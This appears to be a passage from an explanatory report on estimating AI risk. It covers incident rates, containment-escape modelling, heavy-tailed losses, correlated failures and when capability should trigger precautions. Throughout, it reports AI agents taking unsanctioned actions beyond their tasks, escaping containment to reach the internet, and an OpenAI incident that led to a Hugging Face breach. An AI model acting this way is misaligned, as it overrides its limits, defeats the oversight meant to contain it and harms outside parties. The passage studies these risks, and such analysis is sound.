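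These incidents do not provide a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Most of Anthropic's runs probably offered no easy way to reach the internet, while AISI deliberately allowed internet access. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. To calculate a rate, a modeller needs to know how many runs offered an opportunity to misbehave and how many agents used it.

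For this pathway, the expected number of incidents could be written as:

incidents = runs × chance of a way out × chance that the agent uses it × chance that its attack works

If an agent is run a million times, one run in a thousand contains a way out, and the agent tries to use it 5% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those attempts, there would be 10 incidents. Doubling the agent's success rate would make that 20. But a more capable agent may also find ways out that a weaker one would miss, as OpenAI's did. If the share of runs in which the agent finds a way out doubled too, there would be 40. A modeller therefore cannot measure containment once and reuse the figure for the next model.

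People disagree about how much blame the models' behaviour deserves. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls its models' actions misaligned with their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security. The behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs.

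AISI's findings suggest that bad test design is only part of the explanation. Faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. In the most serious case, after the agent had misbehaved and containment had failed, society's defences limited the damage when a person reviewing the agent's code refused to accept it.

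According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. The answers would help estimate the propensity factor far better than a count of incidents does.

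### Why catastrophes are hardest to estimate

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate like the one insurers can calculate from past house fires. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance had been constant since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only values above about 53%, at the usual 5% significance level. Few people think the chance is anywhere near that high, but they need other evidence to support a lower estimate. The chance has probably not been constant either, since the models of 2022 could do far less than today's.

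Damage is another difficulty. Losses from events such as epidemics and cyberattacks can be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A common model of such losses is:

chance that damage exceeds x = (smallest damage / x)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million. If a is 1.5, the median loss is $1.6 million and the average is $3 million. If a is 1.1, the median rises only to $1.9 million, but the average rises to $11 million, and the worst 1% of incidents cause about two thirds of all damage. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless the modeller sets a maximum loss.

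An analyst with 20 recorded incidents could not reliably distinguish a Pareto tail exponent of 1.5 from one of 1.1, because the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.3. A modeller could therefore know the typical loss well and still be wrong about the expected loss by a factor of almost four. Better capability tests would not fix this, because the missing information is about damage.

Evaluators also mostly test one model at a time, while a catastrophe could involve many systems or attackers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every service that depends on it. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of losing their records system. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about one in 40 million. If all ten depend on the same model and only a fault in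 that model can cause a failure, the chance that all ten fail together is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so an estimate based on averages would miss the difference.

### Acting on capability before harm appears

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty.

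One side thinks capability should trigger precautions before anyone has shown harm, because the evidence may arrive too late. The biology trial's results, for example, came too late to cover the newest models. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated OpenAI's incident calls it a major warning shot and thinks there may not be another.

Sceptics think that impressive scores, and incidents from artificial tests, exaggerate the danger. Tom's Hardware accuses Anthropic of marketing Mythos with deliberate fearmongering, and suggests that other models might have found the same flaws. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes the incident as a failure of safeguards in a research setting, and finds no sign that rogue agents are about to take over. The sceptics are right that a score from a test without safeguards does not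 describe the product people use. But the incidents happened inside the companies, where agents were running without those safeguards, so harm could also start in a research setting.

More expensive precautions need stronger evidence. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a disaster that would cause $10 billion of damage. If the precaution costs $10 million, it is worth taking when the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, and a capability score may be enough to make that plausible. If it costs $1 billion, the chance has to be above 20%, and showing that also requires evidence about attackers, safeguards and defences. Capability alone is a stronger reason to delay releasing a model's weights than to delay a service the developer can switch off, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.
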